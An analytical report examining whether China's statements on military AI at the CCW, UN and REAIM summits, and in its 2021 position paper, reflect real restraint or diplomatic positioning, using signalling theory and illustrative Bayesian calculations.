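# China's statements on military AI: evidence of restraint or diplomatic positioning?

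## What has China said about military AI, and who speaks for it?

Since 2016 the Chinese government has issued a series of cautious statements on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). In a position paper submitted to a UN weapons conference, China (2021) asked states to keep weapon systems under human control and asked them, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage". Li Song, the ambassador who presented the paper, said that great powers in particular should exercise restraint, the South China Morning Post reported. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are meanwhile rebuilding themselves around AI, a programme they call intelligentization. China has also stayed out of several international texts that resemble its own, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a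 non-binding set of principles that the United States launched in 2023.

Whether China's statements on military AI show a willingness to hold back or mainly serve its standing depends partly on where China made them and who was speaking.

### The forums and their legal force

China made many of its statements under one treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains few rules. The bans and limits are in its protocols, five so far, which bind the states that accept them. China has joined all five, as it noted in its *Working paper* (2025). One protocol bans blinding lasers, and China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) named that ban as the model for a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous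 weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition.

A new protocol would be legally binding, but it would be hard to agree on because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block it (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Since 2017 the parties have left the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva and drafts reports and possible treaty language. The GGE can only make recommendations, and only the parties can open negotiations, either at their annual meetings or at the review conferences held about every five years.

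Events in 2026 showed how far apart those two stages are. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Eleven weeks later, at the Seventh Review Conference, a clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) recounts how delegates spent the last night cutting the text back until states were asked only to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status. Løvold also holds the United States responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, by contrast lists China among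 the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This is only weak evidence of restraint, since Russia's refusal meant that no other government had to sign anything.

In its 2025 working paper, China called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons, and in October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". One good reason to prefer the CCW is that the leading military powers are all parties to it, and a treaty without them would leave out most of the weapons that matter. The CCW's consensus rule also gives China a veto over anything it produces.

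The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and security. Every UN member has a seat, a majority is enough to pass a resolution, and no state has a veto. But the resolutions it sends to the full Assembly are recommendations, which no state has to follow. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). China had abstained in the committee vote that November, along with North Korea, Iran, Israel and four other states, according to Computer Weekly. The Assembly has returned to the subject every year since. Its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the official tally (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Assembly could still only call on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument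 "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticises that wording as disappointingly modest.

In November 2025 the UN First Committee approved a resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. China therefore did not support it, a year after its leader had affirmed a similar principle with the American president.

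The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and they bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners, as Just Security describes. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a document that states can endorse without taking on any legal duty. China endorsed the first document, in The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024, or the third, in A Coruña in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two but not the third. Of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit, 45 are now listed as endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. RSIS treats such endorsements as a measure of how far states will support limits on military AI. By that measure, China's support has fallen since 2023, though a state can also refuse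 to endorse a text because it dislikes the wording or the other endorsers.

### Who speaks for China

The Foreign Ministry writes most of the statements. The work falls to a fairly small group in its Department of Arms Control and among the diplomats who represent China in Geneva. Li Song, then ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented the 2021 paper and, according to the state news agency Xinhua, described it as China's first proposal on regulating military AI. Li Chijiang, then the department's deputy director-general, led the delegation to A Coruña. By August 2026 he was the disarmament ambassador, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). The department's director-general, Sun Xiaobo, headed the delegation to the First Committee that October.

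These officials share a vocabulary, and they have used nearly the same phrase both as a general appeal for restraint and as a charge against a rival. The 2021 paper asked countries to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, and Li Chijiang made the same request in A Coruña. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Sun accused the United States of being "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", this time over nuclear forces and missile defence.

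These diplomats do not command the PLA, which belongs to the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that directs the armed forces. The foreign minister has no seat on the Commission, and the Ministry of National Defence mostly handles military diplomacy and public statements. Only Xi Jinping can commit both diplomats and generals, because he is general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the Commission. His own statements, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the affirmation with President Joe Biden in November 2024, therefore deserve more weight than an ambassador's speech with the same wording, though they are not treaties.

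The division matters because a text that diplomats write for a conference in Geneva is not an order to the PLA, and the diplomats may not know everything the PLA is doing. In January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile. The Foreign Ministry took twelve days to confirm the test, and foreign analysts wondered whether its officials had known beforehand. A Foreign Ministry paper is good evidence of the position China wants other governments to hear. Finding out what the PLA intends requires looking at what it writes, buys and trains with.

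Uninformed diplomats don't explain every mismatch. In its own account of the A Coruña summit, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces in English, the arms control department asked that weapons always remain under human control. It also announced that China "will advance military intelligentization" while refraining from an AI arms race. The diplomats plainly know about the programme and see no contradiction. In a July 2022 working paper for the GGE, China (2022) had already asked countries to balance legitimate defence development against humanitarian concerns. China has officially offered to use AI responsibly but never to keep it out of its forces, which would be a much stricter promise.

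Chinese newspapers are another source, and their writers can be franker than officials. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, attributed China's refusal to sign in A Coruña partly to the text's vagueness and its bias towards states already ahead. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin added that China is catching up fast in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. That reason sounds plausible and is absent from the department's account, but Jin's article doesn't commit anyone in government to it.

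### Timeline, 2016 to November 2026

The table includes the texts that China declined to support as well as those it wrote or joined.

| Date | Forum | Chinese act | Binding on China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | CCW Fifth Review Conference | Backs a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons | No, a proposal |
| April 2018 | GGE | Submits a paper on how to define such weapons | No, a proposal |
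| December 2021 | CCW Sixth Review Conference | Submits its position paper on regulating military AI | No, a proposal |
| July 2022 | GGE | Submits a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons | No, a proposal |
| February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Endorses the "Call to Action" | No, a political text |
| From February 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | Does not join | No, and not binding on those who join |
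| October 2023 | Belt and Road Forum, Beijing | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | No, a policy statement |
| November 2023 | First Committee | Abstains on the first resolution on autonomous weapons | No, a recommendation |
| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | Does not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" | No, a political text |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | Affirms human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No, a leaders' statement |
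| October 2025 | Foreign Ministry statement | Supports a binding instrument once conditions are "mature" | No, a policy statement |
| November 2025 | CCW annual meeting | Calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons | No, a working paper |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly | Withholds support from a resolution on AI in nuclear command | No, a recommendation |
| February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Does not endorse "Pathways to Action" | No, a political text |
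| September 2026 | GGE | Lets through a consensus text defining lethal autonomous weapons | No, a recommendation |
| November 2026 | Xi's meetings with President Donald Trump | Discusses human control over autonomous weapons, by the US account | No, talks only |
| November 2026 | CCW Seventh Review Conference | Voices support or willingness for a protocol; accepts the weaker mandate | No, a mandate for more talks |

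In ten years, none of these acts has placed China under a legal obligation specific to military AI. China is not unusual in this, since no treaty on the subject exists. The ordinary laws of war do bind the PLA, whether or not a weapon contains AI.

### Restraint and positioning

Restraint here means a country's real willingness to forgo or limit some military uses of AI, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Positioning means using statements to gain reputation, allies, influence over rules or an advantage over a rival, regardless of what the country's own military does. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, offered an early interpretation of China's statements as positioning. Its *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI* argued that Beijing had opened the discussion to look like a responsible international player.

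China's statements on military AI could reflect both restraint and diplomatic positioning. Restraint is about what a government will do with its forces, while positioning is about what it gains by talking, so evidence of positioning doesn't count against restraint. Even if Chinese leaders sincerely feared machines that choose their own targets, they would still enjoy the credit for saying so and prefer rules that constrain the United States more than China. China's appeal against seeking absolute military advantage is consistent with both motives. If every country followed it, the arms competition might slow, and the burden would fall first on whichever country was ahead.

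A government can also use such statements for diplomatic positioning without restraining its military, and in Geneva it would sound much like a government that was exercising restraint. Evidence that China benefits from its statements is easy to find, but it would fit either case. Stronger evidence of restraint would be a weapon or practice that the PLA gave up, or would have to give up, because of what the diplomats said.

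## When does a statement tell us what a government intends?

An insincere government is much more likely to make a speech about restraint than to give up a weapon. Political scientists have built a theory of signalling on that difference. What a government says or does is evidence of its intentions only to the extent that a government with different intentions would have said or done something else.

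### Signals and indices

The American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, a government can send signals with little sacrifice, while indices would take too much sacrifice to fake or are too integral to its make-up. An ambassador's promise that armed drones will always wait for a human order is a signal. An air force's decision to buy only drones that cannot fire without a radio link to an operator would be an index. Enemies can jam radio links, so a government that didn't care about human control would have little reason to accept that weakness.

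Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals, which Snyder treats as the same distinction as the older one between signals and indices. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere government would lose a lot by making or going back on. The older terms are still useful because an index need not be a message. Armies write budgets and training manuals for their own use, which is partly why outsiders learn from them. But a government that knows what foreigners are watching can manipulate indices too, which Jervis also studied.

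Jervis was also puzzled that governments constantly make gestures that require little sacrifice, even though rivals ought to discount them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) recounts that he thought President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were of this kind and did little for the American military position.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public promise that would damage them politically if they broke it. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, as when a government mobilises troops. That money is gone whatever happens next, so spending it suggests that the government cares about the outcome. Many real acts do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed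 out that mobilising troops also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes backing down less attractive.

Quek saw that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the government incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on its later conduct. Those two properties allow four combinations, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four mechanisms to AI. The last column of the table below adds a military example of each.

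| Mechanism | When the government pays | CSET's examples | A military illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies | A public promise that a person will approve every drone strike |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Costly trials of each autonomous weapon before troops receive it |
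| Instalment costs | In the future, whatever it does | Continuing verification, tools to account for AI chips | Yearly foreign inspections of military data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset some of the cost | More interpretable AI models, alternative designs | Dearer drones that an operator can stop, which later save money by causing fewer accidents |

CSET counts policy statements and votes as ways of tying hands, so even a position paper could be a costly signal, but only if somebody would punish the government for breaking it. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and the Communist Party controls the press, so any punishment at home would have to come mainly from inside the Party or the armed forces. Foreign governments could also punish a breach if they noticed it and cared about it.

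Spending money on testing does not prove that a government intends restraint either. An army that wanted its autonomous weapons to work well would test them thoroughly even if it had no interest in limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about research into keeping AI models within written rules. Governments and developers want that research anyway, so paying for it reveals little about their intentions.

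Quek tested the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. High costs of every kind made a signal more credible. Of the low costs, only reducible ones did. Quek recruited the participants online from the general public, and officials judging a rival might react differently. Still, the results suggest that a government cannot gain much trust through small sacrifices.

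### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Much of this theory grew out of the study of threats. An article from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, used Fearon's two mechanisms to examine how the United States and China might deter each other. A promise to limit military AI, by contrast, is meant to make other countries less afraid. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that governments find it harder to make such reassurances convincing than threats.

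Peaceful statements are hard to interpret mainly because a rising state benefits from making them whatever its aims. If it reveals hostile aims while still weak, stronger states may try to contain it, but if it waits, it can pursue the same aims later with better odds. Peaceful and hostile rising states therefore have reason to behave alike for years. Yoder gives China in the early 2000s as an example. Its cooperation with US-led institutions was consistent with peaceful goals, but it also let China keep growing without provoking much opposition. Military AI could create the same incentive. If China is still catching up, as the *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang wrote, it would benefit from calming its rivals even if it had no wish to limit its own forces.

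Sincere governments may also avoid signals that would leave them vulnerable. A country that cuts its forces to reassure one rival is more exposed to that rival and to other countries. Yoder argues that signing an arms control agreement reassures a rival only if the agreement favours that rival, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. A Chinese government with no aggressive plans might still refuse to give up autonomous weapons while American forces were acquiring them.

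Tying hands also works less well for assurances than for threats. Voters and elites often punish leaders for giving way to a rival, but are less likely to punish them for dropping a promise to one. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders were punished less for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or not punished at all. The evidence is mixed, though. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the risk of such punishment can make assurances credible.

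Even a government's actions can leave its aims unclear. Yoder notes that China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, maritime trade or national identity, and the United States would worry much more about some of these than others. Similarly, China might build drone swarms for a war over Taiwan, in which case they would be little evidence of whether it would allow AI a role in decisions on nuclear weapons.

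Observers can also misread honest signals. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that holds back mobile weapons during a crisis to show restraint, but others may think it is abandoning them.

Reassurance is still possible, as Yoder argues. China used to play down Taiwan and the South China Sea, but Yoder argues that it now advertises its willingness to fight over them. A state can threaten on one issue while reassuring on another, so China's harder line on Taiwan does not show that its statements on AI are insincere.

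### Why promises about AI are hard to verify

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much of their reasoning would apply to any country in that position, including China.

One obstacle is that AI might make a country so strong that today's penalties would no longer matter to it. Another is that its aims could change, because leaders change and power may alter what they want. Patell and Guest set out the first problem as a game between two countries:

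1. Country A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. Country B does not.
2. A promises restraint, and breaking the promise would cost it an amount *m*.
3. B decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong.
4. If B holds off, A gains an overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to use it.

An aggressive A would gain *V* from using its advantage, so it keeps its promise only if the penalty *m* is at least as large as *V*. In the basic version of the game, an aggressive A always makes the promise too, because it also wants to avoid an early attack, so the promise doesn't show which kind of country A is. But a high enough penalty can still hold A back. A government may therefore keep a promise it made insincerely, and other countries might be content with that.

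Sunk costs reveal less about a country's intentions in this game. An aggressive country gains more from avoiding an early attack, so it will bear any sunk cost that a restrained country would bear. After that, nothing discourages it from using its advantage.

The stakes in the game are enormous. Most military AI is much narrower, such as software that helps a drone find a tank, and breaking a promise about it would bring a smaller advantage. A smaller penalty might therefore be enough to deter a breach, but other countries would still have to be able to detect one.

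It is hard to detect whether a drone needs a human order to fire, because one that does can look identical to one that doesn't. A software update could also remove that requirement after an inspection. Patell and Guest describe a similar weakness in large AI models: anyone who has a model's internal numbers can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. To trust a promise about such systems, rivals would need to know that the ones they had seen were safe and that no dangerous ones were hidden elsewhere. Checking for hidden systems might require tracking much of a country's computing power.

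*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make it cheaper to adapt civilian AI for military use, and so harder to judge why a country is building them. A large data centre could serve hospitals, an army or both. Inspectors could learn more by looking inside, but CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns of a tension between transparency and security. Few armies would want a rival to study their software.

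A state's behaviour may also become harder to interpret as armed forces automate more decisions, because a dangerous act might result from a software fault rather than a deliberate choice. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* reports research suggesting that security experts would forgive a human error in a crisis more readily than a mistake by an AI-directed system.

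In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage regards credible signaling as an unsolved problem and warns that without progress on it, armed forces and companies will cut corners on safety because they fear others will take advantage of them.

### How much should a statement change our minds?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how much it matters what a government gives up or risks by sending a signal. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for China or any other country.

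Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere about limiting military AI. The government then publishes a statement in favour of human control. Such statements are popular and cheap, so assume that 95% of sincere governments would make one, and 85% of insincere governments would too. The chance that this government is sincere is now:

(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

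The statement has raised the observer's belief from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose that the government had instead scrapped a useful class of autonomous weapons. Assume that 60% of sincere governments would do this, since some would consider it too risky, and only 10% of insincere ones:

(0.50 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10) ≈ 0.86

Scrapping weapons raises the belief that a government is sincere to about 86%, even though fewer sincere governments would scrap weapons than make statements. The increase depends on the ratio of sincere to insincere governments that would take each step, which is six to one for scrapping weapons and barely more than one to one for making a statement. Yarhi-Milo, writing in *International Security* in 2013, describes a view that gives special weight to such cuts because they change what a country can do in a war.

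With the same numbers, if the government keeps its weapons, the probability that it is sincere falls from 50% to about 31%. That is some evidence of bad faith but far from proof, because 40% of sincere governments would have kept their weapons too.

Repeating a statement adds less evidence than it may seem to. Ten such statements would raise belief to about 75% if each were independent evidence. But ministries reuse old wording, and a government that has decided to sound responsible will do so at every conference, so the tenth statement may add almost nothing to the first.

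People who start with different views can also still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the government was sincere would raise that to only about 22% after the statement, but to 60% after the act.

### What cheap talk can do

The example treats a statement only as evidence of motives, but statements can also have effects. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) used a formal model to show that diplomatic statements can change what rivals believe even when making them requires no direct sacrifice. A hostile statement may lead a state that feels threatened to build arms or find new allies, so governments have reason not to make one lightly. This argument gives less reason to believe friendly statements, since they rarely provoke anyone.

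Friendly statements can still help states coordinate. If two governments both want to avoid an accidental clash, neither gains much by lying about how its drones will behave near the other's ships. Even rivals who distrust each other need shared terms before they can negotiate limits, so the text defining lethal autonomous weapons that states agreed on in September 2026 may prove useful. Patell and Guest similarly regard what officials say over time as noisy evidence with some value, but think it may be more useful for preparing stronger commitments.

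A statement can also become harder to go against after a government has made it. Other states can quote it back, and the government may lose influence if it is caught doing the opposite. This is more likely for a government that wants to lead on the subject, as China says it does on AI governance, than for one that rarely mentions it.

Officials can use their government's public position to argue against other officials. Diplomats may cite it when a ministry proposes something that would embarrass them, and engineers may turn it into a technical requirement. Patell and Guest argue that written rules for how a government uses AI can make it slightly harder to break a public commitment. In China, a Foreign Ministry paper probably has less of this effect than a statement by Xi Jinping.

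Refusals to sign a document call for the same caution, because a sincere government might refuse if it dislikes the wording or is unwilling to accept limits that its main rival has rejected. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Israel and Russia joined China and the United States in declining the A Coruña declaration. Again purely as an illustration, if 70% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would refuse, a refusal lowers the probability that a government is sincere from 50% to only about 47%.

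### Four tests

The most important thing to check is whether an insincere government would have lost much by making the statement or would lose much by breaking it. If so, the statement is stronger evidence of what the government intends. When a government proposes a rule for everyone, it also matters who would give up most. China's appeal against seeking "absolute military advantage" is weak evidence by this second test, because China would not be the country giving up most.

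Precision matters because we can only show that a government broke a promise if we can tell which acts would violate it. A pledge that a person will approve every strike meets that standard, but China's support for a treaty "when the conditions are mature" does not, because China can decide when they are. Diplomats often need vague wording to get many countries to agree, so it is not always meant to deceive.

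A promise should also be verifiable: outsiders should be able to find out if the government breaks it. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a drone's software requires a human order. If nobody can check, the government risks little by breaking even a precise promise. Verifiability depends partly on the government's own choices, such as whether it allows inspections or publishes the results of weapons tests.

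A statement is better evidence of intent when it matches the government's behaviour, including what its armed forces buy, practise and write for their own officers. The government's record on earlier pledges also matters, although it may have kept them when it was weaker and had fewer alternatives. Matching behaviour is weak evidence when the government promised only not to do something it never wanted to do.

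## What does the 2021 position paper ask for?

The English version of China's December 2021 position paper has fewer than a thousand words. It opens with the dangers of military AI and then makes requests under eight headings, nearly all directed at "countries" in general. China names some things it opposes but does not announce anything its own forces will do or stop doing.

Western governments were writing rules for their own forces at about the same time. Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses China's paper alongside two Western documents. In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy, which included principles for responsible use. In November a Pentagon unit issued guidelines for applying the Defense Department's ethical principles to the prototypes and products it buys. Officials can ignore guidelines,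 but China's paper gave Chinese officers and engineers no instructions.

### The eight clauses

| Clause | What countries should do | Could outsiders recognise a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Use military AI prudently, not seek absolute military advantage, prevent miscalculation and escalation | Hardly: "absolute" has no definition, and seeking is a matter of motive |
| Military policy | Never use AI as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony | A war is visible, but governments usually say they acted in self-defence |
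| Law and ethics | Obey the laws of war and "national or regional" ethical norms, reduce civilian harm | Sometimes, after an attack; the ethical norms differ by country |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them, restrict military use of AI data | Only with access to the software or to records of its use |
| Research and development | Restrain their own research, hold people responsible, train operators | Not for research; for the rest, only if governments publish their rules |
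| Risk control | Regulate uses of AI by tier, avoid premature use, limit proliferation | For some exports, yes; for "premature" use, no |
| Rule-making | Hold talks and build a universal regime on broad consensus | Outsiders can see who turns up, but nobody has to agree to anything |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries, remove barriers to technology | Often, because governments publish their export controls |

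The clauses from law and ethics to risk control would constrain China most if the PLA applied them strictly. The laws of war already oblige China to review new weapons before using them. But the researcher Gerald Mako notes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, that Beijing lets outsiders see very little of those reviews. Other major powers are similarly secretive. The request for "self-restraint" in research comes closest to restraint in the strict sense, but each government would decide for itself how much was enough. A firm rule on proliferation could also cost China sales of military drones, but China asked only for "necessary measures", without listing any.

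The military policy clause accepts that countries will develop advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate" defences, but it rules out using AI to start a war or undermine the sovereignty of "other countries". Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could argue that an attack on the island would not breach the clause. Megha Pardhi, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution, considered whether China could make a no-first-use promise for AI, as it has for nuclear weapons. She doubted that the promise would be credible, because it is so hard to define what counts as using AI in war. Unlike a nuclear explosion, an army's daily use of AI to sort satellite images may go unnoticed by outsiders.

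### "Absolute military advantage"

China asked every country, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage, but did not say how large an advantage would count as absolute. Because the clause rules out only an absolute advantage, a country that was behind could build as fast as it liked, catch up and even move somewhat ahead without breaching it.

It probably means a lead so large that a rival could no longer defend itself or strike back. Ding and Jiang (2025) describe such a fear in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese journal article on American military AI. They argue that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear forces to preserve its supremacy. They think this could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike in a crisis and set off an arms race in calmer times. They advise China to greatly improve its own capacity for AI-enabled warfare while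 promoting global rules. A government that took this advice would publish appeals like the 2021 paper while building up its forces.

The United States was the obvious target from the beginning. The position paper names no country, but three days after China's diplomats presented it, *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), a commentary in China Daily from the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, accused the United States of treating military AI as a tool for keeping its superiority. In November 2025, the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) accused "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority by expanding its armaments. Its references to that country's alliances in the Asia-Pacific and medium-range missiles stationed abroad leave little doubt that it meant the United States.

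While China is catching up, it gives up little by urging countries not to seek absolute military advantage. If it took a commanding lead, its diplomats would have to argue that the lead did not amount to such an advantage.

### Human control and suspension at any time

In one of the paper's firmest sentences, China wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second requirement is weaker than the first, because a government could meet it by making an effort that failed.

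Each government can decide which weapons are "relevant" and therefore covered by the rule. "Human control" could mean that a person approves each target, or that a machine picks its own targets while a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Mako concludes in an article for the Lieber Institute that China's position fits supervision better than approval of each attack. China later defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that very few systems qualify, which supports that reading.

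The requirement that a weapon can be suspended at any time is more precise. An inspector with access to a drone could test it by ordering the drone to stop in mid-flight. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out any weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link. Giving up such weapons would be a real military disadvantage against an enemy that jams radio links.

CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, covered the position paper and, in the same issue, summarised an article on the PLA's website about drones at sea. In it, PLA writers argued that drones should be able to act independently if they lose contact with other forces. A drone that has lost contact could not receive an order to stop. The article was advice rather than doctrine, and acting independently might mean no more than flying home. But if the PLA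 followed it and let such drones attack, it would have to give up those attacks to comply with a literal suspension rule.

According to another article that CNA summarised, from the armed forces' newspaper, machines will gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while people keep control of planning, final decisions and "top-level control". A Chinese diplomat could describe that arrangement as human control too.

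### Technology barriers and export controls

The final clause contains three requests that have little to do with limiting weapons. China asked developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. It also called for opposition to "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security", and for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

American controls on trade and investment are the clearest example of what China had in mind. In 2019 the US government put SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, on a list that requires American firms to get a licence before selling it technology. On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury accused the company of enabling abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang and banned Americans from investing in it, as CNA reported. SenseTime postponed its stock market listing three days later, on the day China presented the position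 paper. The clause was probably not a response to that ban, since a government paper takes longer than three days to prepare, but the dispute over such controls was already old. The China Daily commentary used nearly the same phrases about ideological lines and technological barriers to accuse the United States.

China has since made the demand more specific. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) told the UN First Committee that the General Assembly had three times adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology. The resolution urges countries to lift "undue export control measures". In October 2026, Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry said that China would submit a draft again, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

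There is a reasonable argument for the clause on man-made barriers. Hospitals and factories use the same chips and software that armies want, and broad export controls can hurt countries that have no AI industry of their own. But in the risk-control clause, China also asked governments to limit the spread of military AI, and export controls are one of the main ways to do that. China gave no rule for telling a justified control from a man-made barrier.

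The clause also affects the bargain the paper offers. If the United States accepted all eight clauses, it would have to relax controls that anyone can look up in return for promises it could not check about research and software.

### First reactions

Chinese Ambassador Li Song called the paper the first of its kind in the CCW, Xinhua (2021) reported. That claim depends on the paper covering military AI in general, since China had already submitted papers on autonomous weapons in 2016 and 2018. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reported that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said the aim was to promote "AI for good", and listed other Chinese contributions to arms control and data governance. The People's Daily commentary described the paper as part of China's effort to "actively lead" security governance for new technologies. Chinese media were openly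 claiming influence for China over the rules, which is positioning by definition.

The Takshashila Institution also concluded that Beijing wanted to look responsible. In a passage quoted in The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), Pardhi went further and suggested that Beijing was probably talking about regulation because it feared it could not catch up or doubted its own capabilities. If that was the main reason, one would expect the appeals to fade as China gained ground, but Sun was still making them in October 2026. This is only mild evidence against Pardhi's explanation, because China may still think it is behind.

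The paper does not mention autonomous weapons by name. A strict requirement of human control would restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves, but the paper lets each government decide how strict to be. A state could build such machines and still say that it agreed with every clause. The Next Web called the paper gibberish and complained that it did not mention restricting them, which is too harsh given the requirement of human control.

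The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, later reacted more warmly. The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* found China's emphasis on a "people-centred approach" encouraging and saw connections with the ICRC's own focus on keeping human control and judgement in armed conflict. China and the ICRC may still mean different things by these similar phrases.

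### What has changed since 2021

The main themes have hardly changed. In October 2025 Shen repeated much of the 2021 preamble almost word for word. Defence Ministry spokesmen use the same language as the diplomats. One of them, Wu Qian, said in November 2023 that weapons should always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*.

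His colleague Jiang Bin went further in March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He was criticizing the United States, but the same standard would be stricter than anything in the 2021 paper if it were applied to the PLA.

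Several additions concern procedure. In April 2025 China sent the UN *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and introduced the slogan of a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". Tests could provide useful evidence if governments published the results, but the document lets each country make its own rules "based on their national conditions".

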